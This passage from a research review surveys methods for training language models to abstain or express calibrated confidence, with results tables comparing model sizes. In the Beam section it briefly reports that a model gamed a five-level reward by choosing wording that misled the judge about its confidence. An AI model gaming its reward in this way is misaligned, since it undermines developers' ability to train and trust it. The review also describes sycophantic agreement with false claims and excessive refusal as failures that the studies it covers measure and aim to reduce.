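When a response is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 0.9 and the true share is 0.4, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. A perfect prediction would give a multiplier of 2. So among these responses, training gives more reinforcement to those whose faithfulness the model predicted more accurately.

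The second stage turns the numerical confidence levels into words without training the model. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites each response with hedges that people had rated as expressing about the same level of confidence. Three annotators strongly preferred the rewritten responses to those from an earlier SFT method, though partly because of Gemini's writing. The hedges were just as faithful when Qwen3 8B did the rewriting.

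The table shows first-stage results averaged over ten sets of questions. A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the model's consistency and whether it was right, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

| Model | Faithfulness, untuned | Faithfulness, ordinary reinforcement learning | Faithfulness, RLMF | Brier score, untuned | Brier score, RLMF |
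|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

With RLMF, faithfulness rose by between 0.29 and 0.30 in all three Qwen models. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward helped the 1.7B and 4B models but not the 8B one. This difference may reflect a training failure rather than an effect of size, because Liu and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning often produced garbled text. The smallest Qwen model's Brier score improved most, by 0.24 compared with 0.12 for the 8B model, but it also started with the worst score.

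The tuned 8B models were more faithful than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though those presumably much larger models had a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Targeted training can therefore matter more for faithfulness than the advantages of a larger model. But the larger models didn't receive the same training, so the comparison can't show whether they would have gained less from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also more accurate than the tuned Qwen3 8B despite being less faithful, with 78% of answers right compared with 57%, and it had a better Brier score (0.15 compared with 0.19).

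### EpiCaR: better discrimination but sometimes worse calibration

*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared three model sizes in each of two families, using repeated SFT instead of preference tuning. In each of three rounds, a model writes solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. It then trains on its correct solutions and on answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether each of its solutions is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

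The table shows the change from the untuned model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems not used in training. A rise in calibration error means worse calibration.

| Model | AUROC, MATH | AUROC, GSM8K | Calibration error, MATH | Calibration error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 3B | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
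| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.23 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.04 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.15 |

Discrimination improved more in smaller models, in both families on GSM8K and among the Qwen models on MATH. But calibration got worse in the smallest model of each family on both sets of problems. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the method works best from about 3B parameters upwards, and suggest that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability before it can learn to evaluate itself.

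The results for Llama 3 1B support that explanation, since the model solved only 3% of the MATH problems and so had very few correct solutions to learn from. Its calibration error of 0.87 after tuning implies an average confidence of about 90%, even though most of its training solutions must have been labeled "no". Its gain in AUROC on GSM8K is also uncertain because it solved fewer than 50 of those problems.

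By contrast, most of the damage that tuning did to Qwen3 1.7B's calibration was a general shift in confidence that a developer could easily undo. Yeom and colleagues also measured calibration after temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with one constant. With this correction, the model's calibration error on MATH was 0.074 before tuning and 0.079 after.

Much of its large gain in discrimination could come from correcting the direction of an existing signal. Before tuning, its AUROC on MATH was 0.41, which is below chance and means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Reversing its confidence scores would have given an AUROC of 0.59, only 0.05 below the tuned score of 0.64.

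### Deference to the user

Sycophancy is a related failure in which a model abandons an answer it would otherwise give to agree with the user, whatever the facts. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce it in Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models from 8B to 540B parameters. They trained the models with SFT on prompts in which an invented professor agrees or disagrees with a claim, and the right response depends only on whether the claim is true. The claims came from existing language datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment.

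The researchers first asked each model about the claims without the professor's opinion and removed those it got wrong, so each model size trained on a different subset of the same 100,000 examples. They did this because the correct label looks random to a model that can't tell whether a claim is true, so the model can't learn that the truth is independent of the user's opinion.

Larger models had more sycophancy to remove, although they usually have fewer wrong answers to withhold in abstention training. Before instruction tuning, the 62B model matched the user's opinion on questions with no right answer 19.8 points more often than the 8B model, and the 540B model did so 10.0 points more often than the 62B model. The anti-sycophancy training reduced agreement on these questions by 8.8 points in the 8B model. The smallest and largest reductions, 4.7 and 10.0 points, were both in versions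 of the 62B model, so these results show no steady relation between model size and the reduction.

The results were much clearer on a test with false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, all the models tended to agree with a false sum if the user did. Afterwards, the larger models rejected almost all the false sums, while the 8B model always agreed with them. Wei and colleagues suspect that the 8B model had mostly been guessing about the training claims. A guess on a two-choice question is right about half the time, so the filter would have kept many claims that the model couldn't judge. A 62B model also behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

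The near-perfect scores may make the larger models look better than they are. The test contained only false sums, so it can't show whether a model can tell true sums from false ones, and a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums but found that the untuned models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognize them. The study did not measure hedging words or calibration.

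### Which studies compare sizes

Four of the six studies gave the same kind of training to more than one size within a family.

| Study | Sizes compared within a family | Training | Which size gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 8B, 70B | DPO on fixed pairs | Discrimination: 70B among base models, unclear among chat models |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | DPO on fixed pairs | No comparison |
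| Damani and colleagues | None | Online reinforcement learning | No comparison |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Online reinforcement learning | Faithfulness: equal; Brier score: 1.7B |
| Yeom and colleagues | 1B to 8B in two families | Repeated SFT | Discrimination: mostly smaller models; calibration: not the smallest |
| Wei and colleagues | 8B, 62B, 540B | SFT | Opinions: no clear order; false sums: 62B and above |

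Only two of those four used preference tuning, and only LACIE trained every size on the same examples. In the other three, the examples depended on each model's own answers or judgments, so some of the differences between sizes could come from the training data. None of the four compared how much the use of hedging words changed at different sizes.

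## Abstention in released models and at successive training stages

Most of the training experiments use models with 70B parameters or fewer, and each deliberately trains a habit. Tests of released models include larger models and can show how well models abstain when their developers had other goals. The main weakness of these tests is that a developer's large and small models may also differ in training data, post-training (all the training after pretraining) and release date, so a gap between them may have little to do with size.

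### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, along with answerable ones for comparison. The questions that call for abstention fall into six kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? |
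| Stale | What is the current audience score of a new television season? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? |
| Underspecified context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
| Underspecified intent | When did we last miss the tournament? |

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a hand-checked sample and detected 83% of the abstentions. Its prompt included the dataset's label for whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label might be wrong. Including the label could have biased borderline judgements towards it and made the tested models look better than they were.

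The models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly 100% on a set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

Size made almost no difference. Averaged over the datasets, recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 8B, 64% for the 70B version and 68% for the 405B version. OLMo 7B scored 54% and Mistral 7B 63%, so recall varied more among three models of about the same size than across a fifty-fold range of sizes within one family. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o.

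An older test found much the same. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models about invented concepts and false premises. The 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 refused 25.5%, 30.9% and 25.1% of these questions. The 7B and 13B base models refused only about 7%, and they refused answerable questions almost as often. In that family, post-training changed abstention much more than size did.

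### Abstention after each stage of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a set of models built on Llama 3.1. Its developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of post-training. The stages are SFT, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for following instructions that a program can check. The table shows mean abstention recall at each stage. The last column gives the recall of Meta's own post-trained versions of the same base models, which went through several rounds of SFT and DPO.

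| Size | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% | 66% |
| 70B | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% | 64% |

Over all three stages, the 70B model gained 17 points and the 8B model gained 7. Nearly all of that difference arose during SFT, which added 8 points at 70B and subtracted 1 at 8B. DPO added 10 points at both sizes. As a share of the abstentions that the model was still missing, DPO's gain was 18% at 8B and 23% at 70B, so DPO does not appear to have helped the small model more by either measure.

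At 8B, SFT and DPO improved recall on most kinds of question, but SFT sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, which the average doesn't show. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such prompts. The final stage then lowered average recall by 1 or 2 points, whereas the earlier stages had raised it. With only one training run at each size, it's unclear how much of this small loss is due to chance.

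Meta's post-training produced the opposite size effect from the same base models, adding 22 points at 8B and 15 at 70B. How much a small model gains relative to a large one can therefore depend on the training recipe. The Tülu models also had an advantage on the part of AbstentionBench that comes from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should decline, because their training data included other examples from the same collection.

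### Reasoning training and a system prompt

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from. Recall fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B to 46% in DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B to 43% in s1.1. The average drop was 24 percentage points (the paper writes "24%"), or about a third of the original models' recall.

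Both reasoning models abstained less even in mathematics and science. In one example, s1.1 received only the last line of a problem, which asked how many bolts something takes. It wrote in its reasoning that context was missing, then assumed the Golden Gate Bridge was meant and answered 1,000,000. The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Longer reasoning raised s1.1's accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

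The loss isn't inevitable, though. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, level with Llama 3.3 70B, and changing its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. The two models that lost recall are fine-tuned versions of open models, so the loss may be due more to that kind of fine-tuning than to reasoning in general.

Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. The prompt instructed the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification if a question was unclear or rested on a mistake. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can repair a model's reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement means that the models could make some of the missing abstentions without further training.

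### Do models refuse the questions they would get wrong?

Most questions in AbstentionBench are unanswerable as posed. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary factual questions, where the right response depends on what the model knows. They let each model refuse questions in a first pass, then made it answer the refused questions in a second. A model was refusing the right questions if its forced answers were wrong much more often than its voluntary ones.

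Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Since each question yields only one refusal decision and one right or wrong answer, they assume that two hidden, normally distributed scores lie behind these outcomes. They estimate the correlation ρ between the scores from the counts of refused and answered questions that were right and wrong, then convert it:

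$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

An estimated ρ of 0.5 gives an index of 0.48. Prompts that made models more or less cautious changed their refusal rates considerably but usually left the index about the same. The index therefore measures something close to discrimination, while the refusal rate also reflects the criterion.

Among 16 models, Pan and colleagues found no strong relation between the index and parameter count, and model family predicted the index best. Their results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, include five pairs of models that can be compared within a family. Some developers don't publish parameter counts, so "larger" sometimes means the more expensive product.

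| Larger and smaller model | Index, larger | Index, smaller | Refusals, larger | Refusals, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.52 | 0.52 | 85% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.27 | 6% | 31% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 32B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 36% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.12 | 42% | 41% |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.5 Air | 0.30 | 0.15 | 79% | 71% |

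The larger model was clearly better in two pairs and about equal in three. GPT-4.1 mini refused five times as often as GPT-4.1 but was no better at choosing what to refuse, so counting refusals alone would have been misleading. Qwen3 32B had the same index, 0.34, with its reasoning mode on and off, which is another sign that reasoning need not damage abstention, at least on questions of fact.

### Epistemic honesty in September 2026

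Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the model's training data ended, obscure facts, and documents with the answer blanked out. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines three measures: restraint, which is the share of responses that abstain or hedge (weight 0.30); the share of responses that avoid an unqualified falsehood (0.45); and calibration, which is one minus the expected calibration error on unqualified answers (0.25).

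| Larger and smaller model | Restraint, larger | Restraint, smaller | Calibration, larger | Calibration, smaller | Quotient, larger | Quotient, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 73.7% | 86.1% | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 27.5% | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Nova Pro, Nova Micro | 44.3% | 43.9% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

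The larger model was better calibrated in all three pairs, but restraint did not vary consistently with size. Differences between families were again much larger, and the four Claude models ranked highest. Some of that lead may come from the scoring, because in a hand-labeled sample the automatic classifier understated restraint by 14 points on average, but by less for Claude models than for others. The Claude models still took the top four places when Şenol and colleagues used the human labels.

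In four comparisons with an older model from the same family, the newer model always had a higher overall quotient, by 0.05 on average. About nine tenths of that gain came from calibration. Restraint barely changed on average, and it fell from 82% to 74% between Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 5 Sonnet.

Şenol and colleagues ran all 14 models without reasoning and left out newer models whose reasoning they couldn't switch off, so their results don't update the 2025 finding about reasoning models.

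### The leading models of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience*, a factual recall test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, provides more recent evidence on reasoning models. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and works much like the truthfulness score. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led in late 2026 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

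Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right, so it apparently still guesses more often than it abstains when it lacks the answer. Even so, greater knowledge has made the best models much more reliable.

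Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers. In one of its earlier 2026 rankings, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Next were two models from the same family, G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%. If the names reflect their sizes, this is another family in which the rate barely depends on size. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that refused every question would score zero.

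In the later ranking, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate while running at high reasoning effort. At least on factual questions, this supersedes the 2025 view that reasoning models abstain poorly. AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of facts, so the result doesn't show whether current models also handle false premises and missing details better. On the blanked-out documents, the 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested abstained or hedged on 96.6% of the questions they checked. However, a visible "[REDACTED]" marked the gap in those documents, whereas nothing marks the missing details in AbstentionBench.

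### Beam: abstention trained on purpose

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes abstention training within a full commercial pipeline. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection trained one version for agent tasks such as coding and another for behavior, then trained a single model to imitate both. The abstention training took place in the behavior version.

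The developers used documents in the pretraining data to generate short factual questions, such as which Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili". They removed questions that were ambiguous, time-sensitive or based on a false premise. The model had probably seen the answers to all the remaining questions, so the training addressed gaps in its memory rather than flaws in the questions.

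Because Beam rarely abstained at first, its abstention training began with a small SFT set of about two thirds abstentions and one third right answers. To select the examples, an earlier version of Beam, already trained this way, answered each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. The abstention examples came from questions it never got right and mostly abstained on, and the right answers came from questions it never got wrong and mostly got right. This set made up 0.9% of all SFT examples.

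For reinforcement learning, the developers sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions whose responses all received the same reward. They then sampled equally from five difficulty bands. A right answer received 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. As with TruthRL's reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The questions made up about 3% of the behavior version's reinforcement learning mixture.

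An earlier five-level reward, which distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, failed because the model learned to choose wording that exploited how the judge inferred confidence. In the final scheme, a hedged answer counts as an abstention.

During training, wrong answers became less common, while accuracy stayed about the same on held-out questions whose answers the model already knew. Reflection AI concludes that the training changed when the model answers but did not teach it new facts. The training also reduced the harm from longer reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. Afterwards, it did so for 12%.

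The finished model scored 10.8 on the AA-Omniscience index, above Nemotron 3 Ultra (8.6) but below Inkling (14.2) and GLM 5.3 (22.6). The index combines knowledge with abstention, so a model that abstains well can still score low because it knows less. Reflection AI published no version trained without these questions, and the other 97% of the mixture could also have affected how the model abstains. Beam has only one size, so we can't tell whether a smaller model would have gained more.

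### Does flat abstention fit the training experiments?

The flat results for released models are compatible with TruthRL's larger gains for small models because the questions differed. TruthRL tested factual questions, which larger models usually get wrong less often, so they have less to gain from abstaining. On a question with a false premise, a model should abstain whatever its size. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain in 34% of the AbstentionBench cases where it should have, and the 405B version failed in 32%. If only the room for improvement mattered, training on such questions should therefore help both models about equally. The equal gains from DPO in the two Tülu models are consistent with this.

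There is also some evidence that abstaining for lack of knowledge and abstaining because a question lacks information are separate behaviors. Across the 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested, scores on invented entities, recent events and obscure facts correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.95. Their correlations with scores on the blanked-out documents were between −0.21 and 0.02, although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Training on one kind of question might therefore do little to improve abstention on the other.

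When developers don't train abstention directly, the rest of the training may still change it. Reflection AI gives an approximate equation for how any behavior spreads or fades during reinforcement learning:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here π is the share of sampled responses that show the behavior, L is its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), and κη is a constant fitted to the training setup. g is the behavior's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations. A related formula, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted the size of reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

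If only right answers earn a reward, g is negative for abstention on any question the model sometimes gets right, so abstention should become less common. That would explain the small losses in the last stage of Tülu 3. If abstaining and answering earn the same reward, g is zero and the abstention rate stays the same as after SFT. The equation also shows why Reflection AI had to add abstentions first. For the same g, the log-odds change about nine times as fast when half of the responses are abstentions as when 3% are.

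Model size isn't in the equation, but it can affect both π and g. Developers often use similar data and rewards for every model in a family, which could explain why abstention varies more between families than between sizes. Other untrained habits don't necessarily follow this pattern. Before any citation training, larger Llama models agreed with people more often than smaller ones did about which sentences need a source.

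## Tests of whether tuning adds an ability or brings one out

A system prompt alone raised abstention on AbstentionBench, so the models already had some of the ability that developers try to train. Prompting a model before tuning it is one of four ways to test for elicitation (bringing out an ability the model already has).

| Test | If tuning brings out an ability | If tuning adds one |
|---|---|---|
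| Prompting or repeated sampling | Does about as well as tuning | Leaves the model near chance |
| Few examples | A small set gives most of the gain | The gain needs thousands of examples |
| Simple probe before tuning | Finds the signal in the model's activations | Finds little beyond how hard the topic is |
| Distant topics | The habit carries over | The habit stays close to the training topics |

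If small models lack the skill, a 1B model's results should match the last column and a 70B model's should match the middle column. If tuning mostly gives every model a better threshold for using the information it already has, both models' results should match the middle column, although the small model's signal may be weaker.

Each test can mislead. A small model may fail the first test because it follows instructions badly. A few examples may be enough to teach a shortcut, such as abstaining more often. A probe learns from labeled examples, so it can find patterns that the model never uses. A habit may fail on a new topic because its threshold is wrong there, even if the model still ranks its answers well.

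### Why a larger gain decides nothing

A small model can gain a lot without learning anything. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the rest contained one edit that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

The gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.89), but the threshold for answering "yes" was off by 4.6 standard deviations. Shifting the threshold by a single number, fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mostly by shifting the threshold in the same way.

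The 8B model in the same family rose from 84.8% to 94.2% when the researchers used its output scores with a fitted threshold. It had scored lower partly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". The small model therefore gained more than three times as many points as the large one, and neither model's parameters changed. A similar problem could explain why Llama 1B started at chance level in Ando and Harada's citation experiment.

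Villuri and colleagues also give an example of a missing ability. In another task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On long paths, the output scores had an AUROC of 0.54 and a probe reached only 0.58, so a new threshold or a better prompt had little to bring out.

### Earlier evidence on self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 0.8B, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters. Each model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. Larger models were better at this in almost all cases. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests the examples mainly taught the models how to use a signal they already had.

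The researchers also fine-tuned the models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. When they trained only on trivia, AUROC on other tasks generally rose with model size. The 52B model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on Python programming and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Adding those last three tasks to the training data raised the scores on them to 0.99, 0.88 and 0.85, so even at 52B only part of the skill had carried over from trivia.

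Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that on open-ended questions, the best prompted model separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the worst tuned model. But about 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful for tuning as 20,000, and the tuned models also worked on new subjects and formats. Mistral 7B, with no coding problems in its training data, had an AUROC of 0.85 on 62 such problems, compared with 0.66 for prompting. Prompting did not match tuning, which suggests that tuning adds an ability, but the small number of examples needed and the transfer to new subjects and formats suggest that it brings one out.

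A probe on the unchanged models was good enough for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended ones required LoRA training. To check what these methods had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced each model answer in the training data with a wrong option but kept the original label, so only the question could help predict the label. LoRA training on this data did about as well as the ordinary probe, so the probe may have mostly detected which questions were hard.

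Mistral 7B was also better at judging Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B was. Some of what looks like self-knowledge may just be knowledge of the subject, which larger models usually have more of.

### Stated confidence from 0.5B to 14B

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven untuned models to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

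| Model | Accuracy, ARC | Calibration error, ARC | After correction | AUROC, ARC | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
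| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

In models below 2B parameters, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. It did modestly better in the largest models, though Gemma 12B was still near chance on ARC. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards a confidence level that barely changed.

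The correction in the table is a two-parameter formula fitted on 200 questions. It cut Gemma 1B's calibration error from 0.69 to 0.03 without changing the order of its confidence scores, so its AUROC stayed at 0.52. Judged by calibration error alone, this would look like a huge gain for a small model.

The correction also had limited practical value. Shen looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among answered questions below 20% with 95% confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold, and all three involved Qwen 7B or 14B.

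The 1B Llama and Gemma models were mostly guessing on ARC, and no internal signal can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Qwen 1.5B is a better test of self-knowledge because it got two thirds of the questions right, but its confidence was still uninformative.

A model may have information about whether its answer is right even when its stated confidence is uninformative. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that stated confidence failed a basic validity check in all seven instruction-tuned models tested. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence of models of this size is nearly useless. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes on unchanged models beat stated confidence in all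 three domains tested.

Some of that signal may again come from how hard the question is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for factual recall, a baseline using only the prompt explained much of what probes found in early layers.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained to detect errors in written reasoning did not improve steadily with model size. Their AUROC was 0.67 for a 7B model, 0.76 for a 14B model and 0.98 for a 72B model, but 0.85 for a different 7B model trained for reasoning. In one test, a probe trained on 20 problems reached an AUROC of 0.96, so the signal was easy to find where it existed.

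### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy on each question as the probability the model assigned to the right option. They trained LoRA adapters and a linear probe to predict this probability before the model answered, then tested them on topics left out of training.

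The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards, and it rose for every model and dataset. But the researchers also changed how they measured confidence. Before training, the model wrote a percentage, and afterwards they read its confidence from the probe. They had no directly equivalent measure for the starting model because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. Some of the rise may come from replacing a poor measure with a better one, and a probe trained on the unchanged model would have shown how much. The adapted models could also no longer answer questions, so this training produced a separate predictor of accuracy rather than a model that answers and expresses doubt.

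The trained confidence reflected two different things, accuracy and output consistency. Output consistency measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives 97% to option B and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if B is right and 1% if C is right. A model whose confidence is based on consistency will be confident in both cases.

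On the academic and medical questions, whose topics were quite different from those in training, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model was very confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which closely resembled the training problems. On that test, the same model's confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

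When models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic or medical questions, their confidence went back to following consistency. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

On the academic and medical data, confidence tracked consistency early in training and accuracy only later. This later improvement appeared on the training questions but not on the held-out topics. On arithmetic, confidence switched to tracking accuracy almost at once, and the change extended to the similar test problems.

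Tuning seems to bring out consistency tracking, since the models learned it quickly, it carried over to distant topics, and it relied on a property of the answers they already gave. It also persisted when Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network, where the probe couldn't simply read the output probabilities. Accuracy tracking seems to be a learned ability, since it required more training and mostly applied to questions close to those whose results the model had seen. On arithmetic, moving the probe to the middle removed nearly all of accuracy tracking's advantage over consistency tracking.

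If this is right, elicitation could help large models more, because consistency is a better guide to accuracy when a model is usually correct. The experiment can't test this because its range of model sizes is too narrow and only one family appears in two sizes. The paper gives the range as 3B to 9B parameters, though one of the ten models, Phi-4, has 14B.

### Training compared with prompting, sampling and selection

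Two studies from October 2026 compared abstention training with ways of using the same model that take less compute. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used Qwen3 14B to test a prompt that stated the required confidence, four versions of online reinforcement learning, and two filters that either showed or withheld the untuned model's answer.

The first filter used the probability that the untuned model assigned to its answer being true, recalibrated on 500 questions. The second was a selector, a LoRA adapter trained on 8,000 graded answers. The table gives results on TriviaQA, averaged over required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. A model that abstained on every question would score zero.

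| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Online reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Model's own confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The recalibrated filter scored higher than every version of reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that the model already had the information. But each training run used only 504 questions, and the results varied widely between runs, so a longer run might have beaten the filter.

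The selector did more than move a threshold. Using the same 8,000 labels only to adjust the model's existing confidence score left the result at 0.024. The selector raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85, so it either learned something new about which answers were wrong or used information missing from the model's own judgment.

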